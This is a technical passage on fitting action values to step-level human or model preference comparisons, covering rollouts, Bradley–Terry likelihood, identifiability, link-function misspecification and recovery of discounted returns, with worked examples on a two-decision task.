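Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm. They assumed only that a correction is better than the movement it replaces, not that it is optimal. They turned each correction into either one comparison of whole paths or 30 comparisons of matching points along the two paths, then used the fitted values to infer the goal of the task. The error (KL divergence from the target distribution over goals) was 0.073 for matching points and 0.703 for whole paths.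 This favours finer comparisons, although the matching points are usually different states and they did not train a robot with the fitted values.

### Comparing rollouts

If a simulator can start from any state, the designer can choose the continuation policy explicitly. A rollout for (s, a) starts in s, takes a and then follows a policy π for a fixed number of steps or until the task ends. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis (2008), in *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration*, estimate Q^π(s, a) by averaging the discounted returns of K rollouts:

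Q̂(s, a) = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_K) / K

They build on a 2003 algorithm that uses such estimates to train a classifier, which then serves as the next policy. The classifier learns which action is best in each state, but the algorithm discards any state where no action is significantly better than all the others. Preference-based approximate policy iteration, a method from 2012, can learn from many of those states as well. It works as follows:

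1. Sample a set of states.
2. In each state, roll out every available action several times, following the current policy after the first step.
3. Compare the outcomes of each pair of actions, and record (s, a+, a−) if one is significantly better.
4. Train a label ranker, a model that puts all the actions in order for any given state. The 2012 version trains one classifier for each pair of actions and adds up their votes.
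5. Adopt the policy that picks the top-ranked action, and repeat from the first step until the policy is good enough or stops improving.

There is no human judge in this procedure. The labels follow Q^π for the current policy, which is why each round needs new rollouts.

The first case study used two standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, and driving an underpowered car out of a valley by building up momentum. Each task came in versions with 3, 5, 9 and 17 actions, and each version had 750 training runs for each method. With more actions, it becomes harder to find one that clearly beats all the others, so the classifier had to discard more states:

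| Task | Actions | States usable by the classifier | States usable by the ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 3 | 59% | 74% |
| Pole | 5 | 40% | 76% |
| Pole | 9 | 27% | 78% |
| Car | 3 | 32% | 45% |
| Car | 5 | 23% | 51% |
| Car | 9 | 15% | 54% |

As the number of actions grew, fewer of the classifier's runs produced a good enough policy, while the ranker's success rate stayed about the same. The success rate also fell for a ranker trained only on comparisons with the best action, so the full ranker's advantage came from comparisons among the other actions, which the classifier ignores.

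The second case study simulated chemotherapy. Each month for six months, the policy chose one of four doses based on the tumour's size and the drug's toxicity. An earlier study had to assign a numerical reward to every outcome and set the patient's death at −60. The 2012 method compared outcomes directly. It ranked survival above death, and it ranked one surviving patient's outcome above another's if both peak toxicity and final tumour size were lower. If each outcome was better on one measure, the method recorded no preference, so the outcomes were only partially ordered. For each pair of doses, it compared ten pairs of rollouts and recorded a preference if one dose led to the better outcome significantly more often.

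The researchers trained the policy on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 others. The death rate was lower under the policy than under any of the four fixed doses or a random choice of dose. The policy also achieved a combination of toxicity and tumour size that no random mixture of the fixed doses could match.

### Why one rollout per action is not enough

The chemotherapy study counted how often one action's outcome beat the other's. When outcomes are random, this can rank actions differently from comparing their expected returns. Suppose a risky action returns 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, while a safe action always returns 1. The risky action has the higher expected return (2 versus 1) but loses 80% of comparisons between single rollouts.

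Bradley–Terry labels reduce the problem without removing it. If a judge sees one rollout of each action and applies the formula to the two returns with β = 1, the probability of preferring the risky action is

0.2 × σ(10 − 1) + 0.8 × σ(0 − 1) ≈ 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.8 × 0.27 ≈ 0.415

A judge who applied the formula to the expected returns would prefer the risky action with probability σ(2 − 1) = 0.73. Scores fitted to the 41.5% put the risky action 0.34 below the other action when it should be 1 above, and more labels make this wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

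The error arises because σ levels off. A return of 10, like any large return, can raise the probability of winning a comparison to at most 1, so rare large successes count for less in comparisons than in the mean. With β = 0.1, σ is close to a straight line over this range of returns, and the risky action wins 52% of the time. A less consistent judge would therefore rank the two actions correctly in this example.

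The usual remedy is to average several rollouts of each action before comparing them. As the number of rollouts grows, the averages approach the expected returns:

| Rollouts averaged per action | Risky action has the higher average | Risky action wins under Bradley–Terry, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 41.5% |
| 5 | 67% | 64% |
| 25 | 90% | 71% |
| No limit | 100% | 73% |

Comparing 25 pairs of single rollouts and taking a majority vote makes the error worse, because the safe action wins most of the pairs. The control experiments of 2012 avoided this by averaging each action's returns before comparing them. In the chemotherapy study, counting wins was a deliberate choice, because the outcomes had no agreed numerical values to average.

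Averaging can take many rollouts when two actions have similar values. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. If the difference between two returns always lies in a range of width R, and the true gap is Δ, the probability that the worse action's average ties or beats the better action's after K rollouts of each is at most exp(−2KΔ²/R²). Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of rollouts needed for the same guarantee. In the example above, R is 10 and Δ is 1, so 150 rollouts per action guarantee an error rate below 5%, though fewer are enough in practice.

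Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis found that the 2003 algorithm used most of its computation on states where the actions were equally or almost equally good. They reduced the computation by up to a factor of ten by stopping early in states with a clearly best action and choosing carefully which state to sample next. Tree search over reasoning steps applies rollouts to language models.

### Labels from critics and other models

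A critic that already estimates action values can label any pair of actions with almost no extra work. For example, the Dual-Feedback Actor of Khorasani and colleagues can use its own critic to generate comparisons. Such labels assume that, after either action, the agent follows the policy whose values the critic estimates.

The critic's errors carry over into the labels unless they are the same for both actions, in which case they cancel. If the critic is wrong by at most ε for each action, it can reverse the order of two actions only if their true values differ by no more than 2ε. In s0, where waiting is worth 1.8 and taking is worth 1, a critic that overvalues only "take", by 1, scores it at 2 and "wait" at 1.8. If the labels always favor the action with the higher score, every label in s0 is wrong. If they are sampled from a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, "wait" wins 45% of the time,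 and a Q-function fitted to them reproduces the critic's gap of −0.2 between "wait" and "take" instead of the true gap of 0.8. Extra labels reduce the random noise but don't correct the critic's error.

Such errors are a particular concern because learning can reinforce them. Liu and colleagues argue that when a critic overvalues the mistakes that led to a human rescue, a policy trained to maximize the critic's estimates repeats them. Comparisons generated by the same critic would also favour these mistakes.

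A separate model can also replace the human judge, as the neural network did in Cai and colleagues' driving experiments. The labels then reflect that model's policy, including its faults. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-4o in this role by asking it to rank the three candidates it had generated for each decision. Its first choice matched the annotator's for 40% of actions, 35% of lines of dialogue, 31% of plans and 29% of importance scores, while random guessing would match about 33%. Agreement was higher, at around 50%, for the questions characters ask themselves and the conclusions they draw from their memories.

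Judging by these figures, GPT-4o's labels would probably have been a poor substitute for the annotators', at least for decisions that directly affect the simulated town. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may agree with people more often. Only one person labelled each decision, so it is unclear how often two annotators would have agreed.

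## Fitting action values by maximum likelihood

The source of the labels determines which action values they reflect, but the fitting procedure is the same for all of them. Maximum likelihood picks the function Q that makes the recorded labels most probable. For step-level comparisons, this means minimising the pairwise loss, a sum over all records (s, a+, a−):

L(Q) = −Σ log σ(β[Q(s, a+) − Q(s, a−)])

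Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. It is near zero if Q scores a+ far above a−, 0.69 if Q scores them equally, and roughly β times the difference if Q scores a+ far below a−. Reward models use the same cross-entropy loss, with summed rewards in place of action values.

### How training adjusts the values

Q depends on adjustable parameters, which may be entries in a table or the weights of a neural network. If p is the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded choice, the gradient of one term with respect to the parameters is

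−β(1 − p)[∇Q(s, a+) − ∇Q(s, a−)]

Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which raises the value of a+ and lowers the value of a−. A typical training loop works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of records at random.
2. Compute Q for both actions in each record.
3. Compute the average loss over the batch and its gradient.
4. Move the parameters a small distance against the gradient.
5. Repeat until the loss on a separate set of records stops falling.

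The factor 1 − p is the probability that the model gave to the option the labeller did not choose. If the model gave the recorded choice a probability of 0.98, the factor is 0.02 and the record barely changes the parameters. If the model gave it 0.02, the factor is 0.98, which is 49 times as large. Records that the model confidently mispredicts therefore change the parameters most.

This speeds up learning when the label is right, but a careless label on an easy comparison has just as large an effect. Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random, which limits the damage. Under that assumption, every answer has a probability of at least 5%, and the factor for the record with p = 0.02 falls from 0.98 to about 0.26. The factor approaches zero for labels that contradict the model even more strongly.

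### Fitting the two-decision task

Suppose that 690 of 1,000 labels in s0 prefer "wait" and that β is 1. Only the difference d = Q(s0, wait) − Q(s0, take) affects the loss. Each of the 690 labels pulls d upwards with a force of 1 − σ(d), and each of the other 310 pulls it downwards with a force of σ(d). The forces balance when σ(d) = 0.69, so the estimate is

d = log(0.69 / 0.31) = 0.80

Its standard error is 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of labels and p is the share that prefer "wait". Here it is 1/√(1,000 × 0.69 × 0.31), or about 0.07. If 881 of 1,000 labels in s1 prefer "good", the estimated difference is about 2.0, with a standard error of about 0.10.

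The second estimate is less precise because one-sided labels carry less information about the size of a gap. With 1,000 labels, a gap of 5 would have a standard error of about 0.39. With a gap of 8, there is roughly a 70% chance that all 1,000 labels agree. If they do, the loss keeps falling as d grows, so no finite estimate exists. Designers avoid this by limiting the size of the parameters, penalising large values or stopping training early.

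If the table of values starts at zero, gradient descent raises one action's value by exactly as much as it lowers the other's. The two values in each state therefore always sum to zero, and training ends with these numbers:

| State | Action | Q* | Fitted value | Q* minus fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | wait | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| s0 | take | 1 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| s1 | good | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| s1 | bad | 0 | −1 | 1 |

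The differences between action values within each state are right, but all four values are wrong as returns. The error is larger in s0 than in s1.

### What the labels leave undetermined

More labels would not correct the values in the table, because adding any number c(s) to every action value in state s leaves the differences in that state, and therefore the predictions and the loss, unchanged. This number can differ between states. A neural network still outputs a definite value for each state and action, but its starting weights and architecture, rather than the labels, determine the offset.

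The labels do not determine the scale of Q either. A gap of 0.8 with β = 1 and a gap of 0.4 with β = 2 both predict that 69% of labels will prefer "wait". Same-state labels therefore identify only scaled advantage differences:

β[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] = β[A(s, a) − A(s, b)]

An agent that simply picks the highest-valued action in each state doesn't need either missing quantity, because neither affects which action that is. They matter when the agent has to compare states, weigh an improvement against a drawback or use the Bellman equation. Finding c(s) takes information from outside the comparisons, such as rewards or known end states.

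Using a single scale β for the whole task assumes that annotators are equally consistent in every state. If their consistency varies between states, so does β, and a fitted gap of 0.8 may represent different amounts of return in different states.

### Which actions the comparisons must link

With more than two actions, annotators do not have to compare every pair. If they compare a with b and b with c, the difference in value between a and c is the sum of the other two differences. But if they compare only a with b and c with d, adding 10 to the values of both a and b would leave the loss unchanged, so the best action in the state remains unknown.

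The comparisons in a state form a graph, with actions as points and a line between any two actions that someone compared. The labels determine all the differences between action values only if the graph is connected, which takes at least K − 1 lines for K actions. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) expresses this condition through the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the compared pairs. The Laplacian of a connected graph has one direction of zero curvature, which adds the same number to every action's value. Each additional unconnected group of actions adds another direction of zero curvature.

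Finite estimates require more than connection. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) restates a stricter condition from earlier statistical work. However the options are split into two groups, each group must win at least one comparison against the other. An action that never loses violates this condition, and its fitted value rises without limit.

Long chains of comparisons also accumulate error. If the standard error is 0.07 for the difference between a and b and 0.10 for the difference between b and c, it is about 0.12 for the difference between a and c. A neural network can estimate differences between actions that nobody compared, because it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Those estimates depend on which inputs the network treats as similar, and there are no labels to check them against.

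Comparisons across different states would supply some of the missing offsets. Suppose annotators compare "good" in s1 with "wait" in s0, and 55% prefer "good". If they are comparing Q*, this share implies that the value of "good" is 0.2 higher. In the table, its fitted value is 0.6 higher, so both values in s1 have to fall by 0.4 relative to those in s0. All four values are then 1.4 too low, and only that constant remains unknown.

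With enough such links, the labels determine the action values up to one constant and the scale. This works only if annotators compare action values. Labels based on regret would split evenly between "good" and "wait" and would carry no information about the states' values.

### Linear action values

Zhu and colleagues analyse maximum likelihood when the scores are linear. A known function φ describes each state-action pair with d numbers, called features, and the score is their weighted sum:

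Q(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a)

For a language model, φ could be the output of the network's second-to-last layer, with only the final layer left to train. The probability of each label then depends on θ·x, where x is the difference between the two actions' features. The loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The estimator is the θ with the lowest loss among those with length at most B and components that sum to zero.

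When the comparisons cover every direction in which the allowed parameters can differ, the error satisfies

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (m²n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here θ̂ is the estimate, θ* is the true parameter vector, n is the number of labels and C is a constant. The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score differences, taken over the pairs that annotators compared. Four times as many labels halve the bound. When some directions are missing, Zhu and colleagues add a small regularisation term to both sides.

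The number m is the smallest slope of σ over the range of score differences that the allowed parameters can produce. It falls from 0.105 for differences of up to 2 to 0.0066 for differences of up to 5, so keeping the same guarantee over the wider range would take about 250 times as many labels. This increase is a worst case, but it arises because σ is nearly flat where one action is much better than the other, which is also why the standard errors grow in the two-decision task.

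Zhu and colleagues first derive the bound for tasks with a single decision, where the score is the immediate reward. For tasks with many steps, they assume that Q* is linear in the features and that the labels depend on differences in Q*. The estimator and the bound carry over unchanged because the likelihood contains only score differences, whatever the scores represent. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) instead fit the optimal advantage, with separate parameters for each time step, and choose the action with the highest fitted advantage.

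Both versions assume known features in which the long-run value is linear. Such features are harder to find than ones that describe the next reward. For nonlinear scores, Zhu and colleagues prove that the true parameters still minimise the loss with unlimited data. But their error bound in this case includes a term that depends on the curvature of the score function and does not shrink as the number of labels grows. They leave open whether a better bound is possible.

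### When plain maximum likelihood picks a bad action

A small average error on the compared pairs does not guarantee a good choice of action. Zhu and colleagues construct a single-state example with four actions and true parameters θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

| Action | Features | True score | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with a₁, one with a₃ |
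| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

The n − 1 comparisons between a₁ and a₂ give information only about the second parameter, and only the single comparison between a₂ and a₃ gives information about the first. The worse action, a₂, wins that comparison about 27% of the time. When it does, the estimate of the first parameter is positive instead of −1, and the agent picks a₁ or a₂. Both actions have values at least 1 lower than that of a₄, the best action.

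More comparisons of a₁ with a₂ do not help. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 for any n, even though the average error on the compared pairs shrinks towards zero. Simulations with 10 to 500 labels, repeated 100 times for each sample size, showed the same pattern.

Their remedy is a pessimistic algorithm, which considers all parameters consistent with the data and picks the action, or policy, whose worst-case score is highest. In the example, the first parameter is so uncertain that a₁ and a₂ have very low worst-case scores, and the loss falls in proportion to 1/√n.

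Pessimism is harder to apply to action values in tasks with many steps. It requires a lower bound on Q^π for every policy π under consideration, but the labels provide bounds only on Q*. Zhu and colleagues therefore guarantee good behaviour in that setting only when the comparisons cover all the feature directions well. A designer who can choose the queries could instead collect the missing data. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose feature difference the existing comparisons cover least. In the example, that would be a₁ and a₃ or a₂ and a₄, and either comparison would provide information about the first parameter.

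### Rankings of more than two actions

An annotator who has studied a state can often rank several actions at little extra cost. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating them as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of K actions, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With β = 1, the probability of ranking three actions a, b, c in that order is

[e^Q(a) / (e^Q(a) + e^Q(b) + e^Q(c))] × [e^Q(b) / (e^Q(b) + e^Q(c))]

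where the state is omitted for brevity. An annotator who only picks the best of three, without ordering the other two, supplies just the first factor.

One way to fit Q to rankings is to maximise their Plackett–Luce probability. Another is to split each ranking into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs and apply the pairwise loss to them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following language model. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the true parameters. With enough data, the first method is more precise because it uses the correct probability of the whole ranking.

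They tested this in simulations with three features, rankings of four or nine actions, and 10 to 500 rankings. The full method had the smaller error as the data grew, and the difference was larger with nine actions than with four. Splitting is still convenient because it needs no new code, but the pairs from one ranking are not independent. A ranking of nine actions yields 36 pairs, and standard errors that treat them as 36 separate judgements will be too small. Longer rankings are also harder for annotators, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to compare no more than seven options at once.

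### When the link function is wrong

The link function turns a score difference into a probability. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic function σ. *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that this choice is convenient because, if the model is correct, the log-odds of each preference equal the true score difference. But people's preferences may not follow a logistic curve. The older Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the cumulative normal distribution, and some researchers use a straight line.

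The choice of link changes the size of the estimated differences. The same labels from the two-decision task give these results:

| Link | "wait" minus "take" (69%) | "good" minus "bad" (88.1%) | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.80 | 2.00 | 2.5 |
| Cumulative normal | 0.50 | 1.18 | 2.4 |
| Straight line, ½ + d | 0.19 | 0.38 | 2.0 |

All three links favour the same action in each state. With two actions, any increasing link that gives 50% to a tie will favour that action, because the action with more than half the labels gets the higher value. The absolute sizes matter less, since the labels don't determine the scale. But the links also disagree on the ratio, which is a problem for a designer who wants discounted returns and has to know whether the mistake in s1 loses 2 or 2.5 times as much return as the mistake in s0.

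Comparisons among three actions can test the choice of link. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer a to b and 73% prefer b to c. The logistic link predicts that 88% will prefer a to c, the normal link predicts 89%, and the linear link predicts 96%. A few hundred labels can rule out the linear link, but it takes thousands to distinguish the other two. Because their predictions are so close, choosing the wrong one of those two does little harm over this range.

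If the link is wrong, there may be no scores that match all the labels. Suppose a is preferred to b, b to c, and a to c, each in 73% of labels, so that each comparison has log-odds of 1. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines Bradley–Terry scores in such cases as the least-squares fit to the log-odds, with the scores summing to zero. Here the fitted scores are 0.67, 0 and −0.67, which predict shares of 66%, 66% and 79% instead of 73% for each. Maximum likelihood gives nearly the same scores when all pairs have the same number of labels. Otherwise it fits the most frequently compared pairs more closely, so the estimated values depend on how often the designer asked about each pair.

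The fitted order can also be wrong if labels come from single outcomes, as in the rollout example with a risky and a safe action. *AnyRank* (2026) gives a similar case with three policies, where Bradley–Terry ranks a policy that earns 1 with probability 0.7 above one that earns 0.85 on average. Changing the link function would not fix this, because such labels depend on more than differences in expected return.

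### Learning without knowing the link

One response is to estimate the link along with the scores. Yamasaki alternates between fitting the scores with the current link and fitting the best non-decreasing link with the current scores. Each round keeps or improves the fit to the training data. The method improved predictions and rankings in tests on simulated data and on football, baseball and tennis results. However, the loss is no longer convex in general, so training may settle on scores that are not the best.

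Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, asks when this can recover the right policy. In his setting, an agent makes one decision in each state, and labels follow an unknown increasing function, the link, of the reward difference. The target is the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed distance of a reference policy. Adding an offset to all the scores in a state, or multiplying all scores by a common positive factor, does not change this policy. Same-state labels leave the same offsets and scale undetermined when the link is known.

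If each state had only two actions and the link were unknown, the data would determine much less about the scores. Someone could cube every score difference and adjust the link to compensate, and all the predictions would stay the same. A third action prevents this because differences have to add up. If a is 1 better than b and b is 1 better than c, then a is 2 better than c. Cubing turns these differences into 1, 1 and 8, which no set of scores can produce. Kallus proves that if the data contain enough triples of actions, with differences of many sizes, the only change that can still be compensated for this way is multiplying every difference by the same constant. The proof uses only differences within a state, so it also applies to action values, provided that the same link holds in every state.

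Kallus proposes three methods. PSPO searches jointly for the policy and the best increasing link. OSPO estimates the link at each stage by regressing the labels on the current score differences. RSPO compares records with each other and adjusts the policy so that the predicted advantage of an action is larger in records where it won than where it lost.

He tested them against DPO, which assumes a logistic link, in a simulated task with ten actions and 1,000 labels, repeated 1,000 times. When the link was logistic, all the methods did well. As the link moved away from logistic, DPO got steadily worse, and so did RSPO, whose practical version also uses a logistic loss. PSPO changed little but was weaker to begin with, and OSPO did best throughout. Avoiding the logistic assumption therefore didn't hurt OSPO's performance here, though the distorted links in the test were quite unlike the logistic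 curve, with a nearly flat stretch around zero.

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function*, argue that without a known link there is no likelihood to maximise, so a full reward function cannot be recovered by maximum likelihood. Kallus's results qualify this, at least for single decisions with varied comparisons, because his methods estimate the link from the same data. Zhang and Ying's algorithm, ZSPO, updates the policy directly instead of estimating values. It makes a small random change to the policy, and evaluators compare trajectories from the old and new versions. If the new version wins the majority vote, ZSPO moves the policy in the direction of the change, and if it loses, in the opposite direction.

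ZSPO needs only a smooth, increasing and symmetric link with a positive slope at zero. Zhang and Ying prove that it approaches a policy that no small change would improve, up to an error that depends on how well evaluators can tell similar policies apart. They tested it on a ten-step grid task, with 1,000 trajectories between updates and 100 simulated evaluators for each comparison. When the labels were generated with a logistic link, ZSPO matched the best methods that were given the link. When the link was linear, it did better than DPO and a reward-model method that assumed a logistic link. ZPG also used the wrong link, but its estimates still had the right sign, so it reached a return similar to ZSPO's, though more slowly.

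The algorithm works with whole trajectories and produces a policy, so it can't replace a fitted Q-function. A majority vote on two actions in the same state similarly ranks them without measuring the gap, which is enough to choose between them but not to calculate either action's value.

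## From fitted differences to discounted returns

A Q-function fitted to step-level comparisons ranks the actions within each state, which is enough for choosing actions. A discounted return, however, adds up rewards from different states, and designers need returns to tell whether a new policy is worth its cost. In the two-decision task, the values fitted to the labels were 0.4 for "wait", −0.4 for "take", 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", whereas the true values are 1.8, 1, 2 and 0.

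Five pieces of information close this gap:

| Information | What it supplies | In the two-decision task |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor γ | how much later rewards count | 0.9 |
| Transitions, or sampled next states | which states follow each action | "wait" leads to s1 |
| Continuation policy | which action-value function the labels reflect | the best action in s1 |
| Normalisation for each state | the offset c(s), which same-state labels leave free | "wait" and "bad" both give a reward of 0 |
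| Anchor for scale | the size of a fitted gap in units of reward | "good" gives 2 more than "bad" |

The first three items in this list are enough to rank whole policies by their returns. Adding the anchor for scale gives the size of the differences between those returns, and adding the normalisation gives the returns themselves.

### The reward implied by a fit

The Bellman equation calculates action values from rewards, but it also works in the other direction. Moving the future term to the other side gives the reward that a fitted Q-function implies:

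r̂(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − γ E[V̂(s′)]

If the labels follow Q^π, V̂(s′) is the average of the fitted values over the actions that π takes in s′. If they follow Q*, it is the highest fitted value in s′. Either way, V̂(s′) is zero once the task has ended. In the two-decision task, the implied reward for waiting is 0.4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5. The other three actions end the task, so their implied rewards equal their fitted values.

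These are not the true rewards, because each fitted value contains an unknown offset. Suppose Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c(s). Then V̂(s) is also too high by c(s), and substituting both into the formula gives

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γ E[c(s′)]

The extra term is an example of potential-based shaping, which changes rewards without changing which policies are optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) credits the idea to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues and writes the extra term as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential Φ is any function of the state that is zero in terminal states. Here Φ is −c.

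Shaping has little effect on returns because the extra terms cancel along a trajectory. The first step contributes c(s₀) − γc(s₁), the second contributes γc(s₁) − γ²c(s₂), and so on, leaving only c(s₀) whatever the agent did. In a task that never ends, the last uncancelled term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and c is bounded. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, the average of c over the starting states.

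In the two-decision task, c(s₀) is −1.4. The policies "take", "wait, then good" and "wait, then bad" have implied returns of −0.4, 0.4 and −1.4, compared with true returns of 1, 1.8 and 0. Each implied return is 1.4 too low, so all the differences between policies are correct.

No further processing of the fit can recover the missing level. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything calculated from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous as that object. They add that ambiguity is harmless when every candidate reward function gives the same answer, as happens here for differences in return between policies. Recovering the returns themselves requires only one more number, the true return of any one policy. Knowing that "take" returns 1 fixes c(s₀) at −1.4, which determines the other two returns. Recovering every action value requires more information, because c can differ in every state.

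### Using optimal advantages as rewards

A common choice of offset makes the highest fitted value in each state zero. If the labels follow Q*, the result is the optimal advantage function: 0 for "wait", −0.8 for "take", 0 for "good" and −2 for "bad". The state values are then all zero, so the implied rewards are the advantages themselves. The table compares returns calculated from the true rewards with returns calculated from these advantages, first at γ = 0.9 and then at γ = 0.3:

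| Policy | True return, γ = 0.9 | From advantages, γ = 0.9 | True return, γ = 0.3 | From advantages, γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | 1 | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| wait, then good | 1.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| wait, then bad | 0 | −1.8 | 0 | −0.6 |

At γ = 0.9, all three returns shift by −1.8 and keep their order. At γ = 0.3, the shift differs between policies. "Take" (−0.8) now appears to be the worst policy although it is the best, and it ranks below "wait, then bad" (−0.6), which is actually the worst. The advantage of −0.8 for "take" already includes a comparison with the reward of 2 in s1, discounted by 0.9, and changing γ afterwards does not change that discount.

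Changing the environment causes the same problem. Suppose waiting leads to s1 only half the time and otherwise ends the task with no reward. At γ = 0.9, "wait, then good" is worth 0.9, so "take" is better. But the old advantages still give 0 for "wait, then good" and −0.8 for "take". A designer who expects γ or the transitions to change has to recover the true rewards and then recalculate the returns.

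### Returns from observed choices

Economists face a similar problem when they use dynamic discrete choice models to infer people's rewards from repeated decisions, such as when to replace a machine. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the log ratio of two actions' choice probabilities identifies the difference between their action values, but not either value. This is the Bradley–Terry relationship, with choices among all available actions in place of pairwise labels.

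van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that such choices determine the differences between policies' returns. They consider an agent that chooses better actions more often but always keeps some randomness. The agent maximises its rewards plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The analyst knows γ and the transitions, or can estimate the transitions from data, but never sees a reward.

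Their method uses the logarithm of each action's probability as if it were the action's reward. In the two-decision task, such an agent would choose "good" 88.1% of the time and "wait" 71.4% of the time. The preference for "wait" is slightly stronger than the 69% under Q* because of the bonus for random choices in s1. The log-probabilities are −0.34 for "wait", −1.25 for "take", −0.13 for "good" and −2.13 for "bad". At γ = 0.9 they give these returns:

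| Policy | True return | From log-probabilities | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | 1 | −1.25 | −2.25 |
| wait, then good | 1.8 | −0.45 | −2.25 |
| wait, then bad | 0 | −2.25 | −2.25 |

The shift is the same for every policy, so the differences are exact. The result holds only for the γ and the transitions that shaped the agent's choices. The choices also don't determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling both the rewards and the entropy bonus would produce the same behaviour. Van der Laan and colleagues set the weight on the bonus to 1 and measure returns in the resulting units.

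The rewards themselves require a normalisation. The analyst picks a reference policy and supplies its average immediate reward in every state. The simplest version uses one anchor action per state, an action whose reward the analyst knows. If the anchors are "wait" and "bad", both with a reward of 0, the calculation has three steps:

1. Evaluate the policy that always takes the anchor actions, with log-probabilities as rewards. Its value is −2.13 in s1 and −0.34 − 0.9 × 2.13 = −2.25 in s0.
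2. Find the value of each other action if the anchor policy follows. This is −0.13 for "good" and −1.25 for "take", since both end the task.
3. Subtract the anchor's value in the same state. This gives −0.13 + 2.13 = 2 for "good" and −1.25 + 2.25 = 1 for "take", which are the true rewards.

A sample of observed rewards can replace the assumption. If the rewards followed actions drawn from the reference policy, their average in each state gives the normalisation.

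Rawat and Rust warn that assuming an anchor's reward is "far from innocuous", because a wrong assumption fits the observed behaviour just as well as a right one. Suppose the analyst keeps the reward of 0 for "wait" but assumes that "good" also gives 0. The same three steps then produce rewards of −0.8 for "take" and −2 for "bad". These are the optimal advantages, which rank the policies correctly in the original task but wrongly when waiting fails half the time. Observing behaviour in more than one environment can expose the mistake. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transitions determines the rewards up to a constant.

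### Improvement over a known policy

If the labels follow Q^π and the designer knows π, normalisation requires no information about rewards. The designer subtracts the policy's average fitted value in each state:

Â(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − Σ_b π(b | s) Q̂(s, b)

The offset c(s) appears in both terms and cancels. The result averages to zero under π, as an advantage should, and equals A^π apart from scale and fitting error.

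These advantages are enough to calculate how much better or worse any other policy π′ would be. If J(π) is the expected return of π from the start of the task, the performance difference lemma gives

J(π′) − J(π) = E[A^π(s₀, a₀) + γA^π(s₁, a₁) + γ²A^π(s₂, a₂) + …]

where the expectation is over trajectories generated by π′. The proof uses the same cancellation as shaping. Under the Bellman equation, A^π(s, a) equals r(s, a) + γE[V^π(s′)] − V^π(s). Adding up the rewards along the trajectory gives the return of π′. The V^π terms cancel between neighbouring steps, except for −V^π(s₀), whose average is −J(π).

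A policy that chooses at random in both states of the two-decision task has a return of 0.95. Its action values are 0.9 for "wait" and 1 for "take", so their advantages are −0.05 and 0.05. In s1, "good" has an advantage of 1 and "bad" has −1. By the lemma, switching to "wait, then good" changes the return by −0.05 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.85, which matches the true change from 0.95 to 1.8. Waiting has a slightly negative advantage under the old policy, but it increases the return when the agent also switches to "good" in s1.

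The calculation has to use the states the new policy visits. Cai and colleagues define a discounted state distribution for a policy, which weights each state by how often and how early the policy reaches it. The improvement is the average advantage of the new policy's actions under the new policy's distribution, divided by 1 − γ. The random policy reaches s1 only half the time, so using its distribution instead would give −0.05 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.40, less than half the true improvement. A designer therefore needs a simulator, a model of the transitions or a way to reweight old data.

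Small errors in the fit can also add up. If every advantage is wrong by up to ε, the estimated improvement can be wrong by up to ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 per step could become an error of 5 in the return. Such errors often don't change the ranking of actions in each state, so a fit can be good enough for choosing actions and still give poor estimates of returns.

### Mistaking advantages for rewards

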